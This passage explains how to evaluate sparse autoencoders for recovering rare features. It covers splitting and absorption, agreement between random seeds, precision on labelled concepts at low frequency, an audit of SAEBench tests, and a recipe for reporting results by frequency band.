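A perfect score would show only that a design works on data that are sparse sums of fixed directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. A design that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a language model, and passing does not guarantee that it will.

### When direction and activation recovery disagree

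*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that, in general, neither direction recovery nor activation recovery implies the other. They coincide under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event. Otherwise, the training objective can favour directions that help reconstruction but match no atom, even with unlimited data. An encoder with a single ReLU per latent is also limited because a linear threshold may not be able to separate the samples that contain a given atom from the rest.

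Splitting produces correct directions with incomplete activations. In the model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), several latents have exactly the same direction and divide the firings between them. If n latents share an atom's firings equally, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/n, so its F1 is

2/(n + 1).

With four latents the F1 is 0.4, although the cosine with the atom is 1.

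Absorption can produce both kinds of mismatch at once. In the Python example, suppose the general atom and the library atom are orthogonal and have equal coefficients whenever both are active. A single latent can then represent their sum. It fires exactly when the library atom is active, but its cosine with that atom is 0.71, so a direction test with a threshold of 0.9 would count the atom as missing. Another latent has the general atom's direction but doesn't fire on any token about the library.

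Variation in an atom's strength also affects the two scores differently. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made coefficients vary more, directions became more accurate for every design, but F1 fell. They suggest that strong firings make a direction easier to find, while weak firings are hard to tell from interference. The problem with weak firings is likely to be severe for a rare atom, because far more samples lack the atom than contain it.

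### Agreement between random seeds

When the atoms are unknown, an analyst can train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, match the latents one to one and measure how similar each pair is. Latents that appear in only one run are more likely to be accidents of training. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features were shared between runs. Song and colleagues also proposed in 2025 using this agreement as a routine measure of quality.

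The figure may be low because each run finds a different subset of the real atoms, in which case combining several runs would recover more of them. Or it may be low because most of the unmatched latents correspond to no atom, in which case combining runs would only add more errors.

Across methods and settings, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between dictionaries had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions in their synthetic data. For coefficients, the correlation was 0.99. This is good evidence that agreement can be used to rank whole dictionaries. But because every data point is an average over a complete dictionary, the result doesn't show that each latent on which two runs agree is an atom, or that the relationship holds among rare ones.

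If a latent has cosine c with its atom in both runs, and the errors point in unrelated directions, the two latents have cosine c² with each other. The TopK autoencoders for 6,144 equally common atoms fit this well, with a recovery of 0.81 and an agreement of 0.67. Agreement far above c² means that the runs share their errors. With 12,288 atoms and α = 1, matching pursuit had an agreement of 0.60 but a recovery of only 0.19. More than 2,000 of its latents were near-copies of others, and copies of one wrong direction can match well across runs. The problem was visible in the coefficients, whose agreement was only 0.05.

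Shared training data can cause a similar error for rare atoms. In the million-atom example, suppose an atom fires nine times in the data and a method averages those nine samples. Their average has a cosine of 0.71 with the atom. Two runs on the same data would still agree perfectly, because they would average the same samples with the same interference. If the runs used different documents, each with nine firings, the cosine between their averages would be only about 0.5. For their language models, Choi and colleagues used the same 500 million tokens for every seed and changed only the order, so those agreement scores cannot reveal this kind of error.

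On those models, ConSDL's average agreement was 0.85 for Pythia-160M and 0.88 for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for TopK. These averages can't support a claim about rare features unless they are broken down by frequency, because the agreement may come mostly from frequent latents. In Peng and colleagues' result for text embeddings, the latents that matched across data mixtures were mostly the more frequent ones. Even a breakdown would cover only atoms that have latents, so two dictionaries that both lack the rarest quarter of the atoms could still agree perfectly on the rest.

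### Labelled concepts of known frequency

Some features, such as the Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, correspond to concepts that can be identified independently of the dictionary. To learn about rare features, an analyst needs many such concepts with a wide range of frequencies, and a count of how often each appears in unselected text. The analyst picks the best latent for each concept on one part of the data and scores it on another. Using the same part for both would be misleading for rare concepts, because among a million latents some will fit a handful of examples by chance.

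Precision and recall need different samples:

- For precision, take a random sample of the latent's firings in ordinary text and check how many contain the concept.
- For recall, take a random sample of the concept's occurrences and check how often the latent fires.

This avoids labelling an entire corpus. Looking only at the texts that activate a latent most strongly is not enough because, as Shi and colleagues point out, those texts can still match the concept when absorption keeps the latent from activating on other texts that contain it.

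Many benchmarks use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which hides the main difficulty with rare concepts. The table shows a latent that fires on 99% of a concept's tokens and on 1% of all others.

| Concept's frequency | Accuracy on balanced data | Precision in ordinary text | F1 in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
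| 1 in a million | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Nearly every firing for the rarest concept is a false alarm, even though its balanced accuracy is the same as the most common concept's. A higher threshold might remove many of these false alarms, but an analyst using balanced data would have no reason to look for one.

When no latent matches a concept, the model may have no single atom for it. For example, Chanin suggests that a model could represent the letter L through separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. If a supervised probe such as logistic regression detects the concept in the activations but no latent does, the model has the information and the dictionary lacks a single latent for it. A probe cannot test for features that nobody has thought to label.

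### How reliable the standard benchmarks are

The usual scores for sparse autoencoders come from SAEBench, a suite of tests on language models. Chanin audited it by repeating tests with new random seeds, tracking scores during training, and applying versions of the tests to 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench.

Sparse probing, which detects a concept from a few latents, tracked the true recovery of directions best. Its accuracy with one latent per concept had a rank correlation of 0.70 with that recovery. With 16 latents, its accuracy no longer separated good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% on single atoms among the 4,096 most common, although the true direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

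The 113-task version of sparse probing is the most repeatable. Chanin estimates that two single results must differ by at least 0.004 with one latent, or 0.008 with five, to exceed the noise from rerunning the test. BeFOND's lead over standard autoencoders passes the threshold with one latent (0.015) but not with five (about 0.003). Differences between training runs add noise that these thresholds don't include.

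Spurious correlation removal did much worse. Like the experiment on professors and nurses by Muhamed and colleagues, it trains a classifier on two concepts that always occur together, then removes the latents for one of them to see how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin ran this test on a perfect dictionary, with the true atoms and their exact activations, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher. The results for professors and nurses are therefore weaker evidence that specialised autoencoders recover more features. Chanin also advises against a related test, targeted probe perturbation. When it removed many latents, its scores fell as training went on.

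The audit is limited for rare atoms because Chanin could not build a version of spurious correlation removal for the 12,288 less common atoms, which fire too rarely. Even an atom with a frequency of 5 × 10^(−4) fires only about 30 times in the pool of 60,000 samples, and two such atoms would hardly ever fire together.

Trained autoencoders also need to be compared with a random baseline. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained autoencoders on sparse probing, causal editing and how well a language model could explain the latents.

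### A reporting recipe

A report on rare features should give four things:

1. *Scores by frequency band.* Divide the atoms or labelled concepts into bands that each cover a factor of ten in frequency. Give direction and activation scores for each band where both are available, and count a missing atom as zero. For a comparison between seeds, use bands of latents and say that missing atoms are not included.
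2. *Firings per band.* State how often a member of each band fires in the training data, without counting repeated passes, and how often it fires in the test data.
3. *Seeds.* Train at least three runs, on different documents if possible. With three runs, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. With five, it extends about 1.2.
4. *Intervals within each band.* If a band has 100 concepts and the dictionary recovers 90, the 95% interval is 83% to 94%. With nine out of ten, it is 60% to 98%. For the recall of a single latent, count documents instead of tokens, since rare features fire in bursts.

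The table applies the first two items to the million-atom example, with 8 billion training tokens and the 20 million test tokens that Choi and colleagues used for their language models.

| Frequency | Atoms | Firings per atom in training | Firings per atom in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10^(−2) | 69 | over 80 million | over 200,000 |
| 10^(−3) to 10^(−2) | 625 | 8 million to 80 million | 20,000 to 200,000 |
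| 10^(−4) to 10^(−3) | 6,250 | 800,000 to 8 million | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) | 62,500 | 80,000 to 800,000 | 200 to 2,000 |
| 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) | 625,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | 20 to 200 |
| below 10^(−6) | 305,000 | 5,600 to 8,000 | 14 to 20 |

The two rarest bands contain 93% of the atoms. Both have enough training data by the earlier averaging calculation, but the test set is too small for the last band, because getting 100 test firings of the rarest atom would take 144 million tokens. Choi and colleagues also count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one sample in a million, so even a perfect latent for any of the 305,000 atoms in the last band would probably count as dead.
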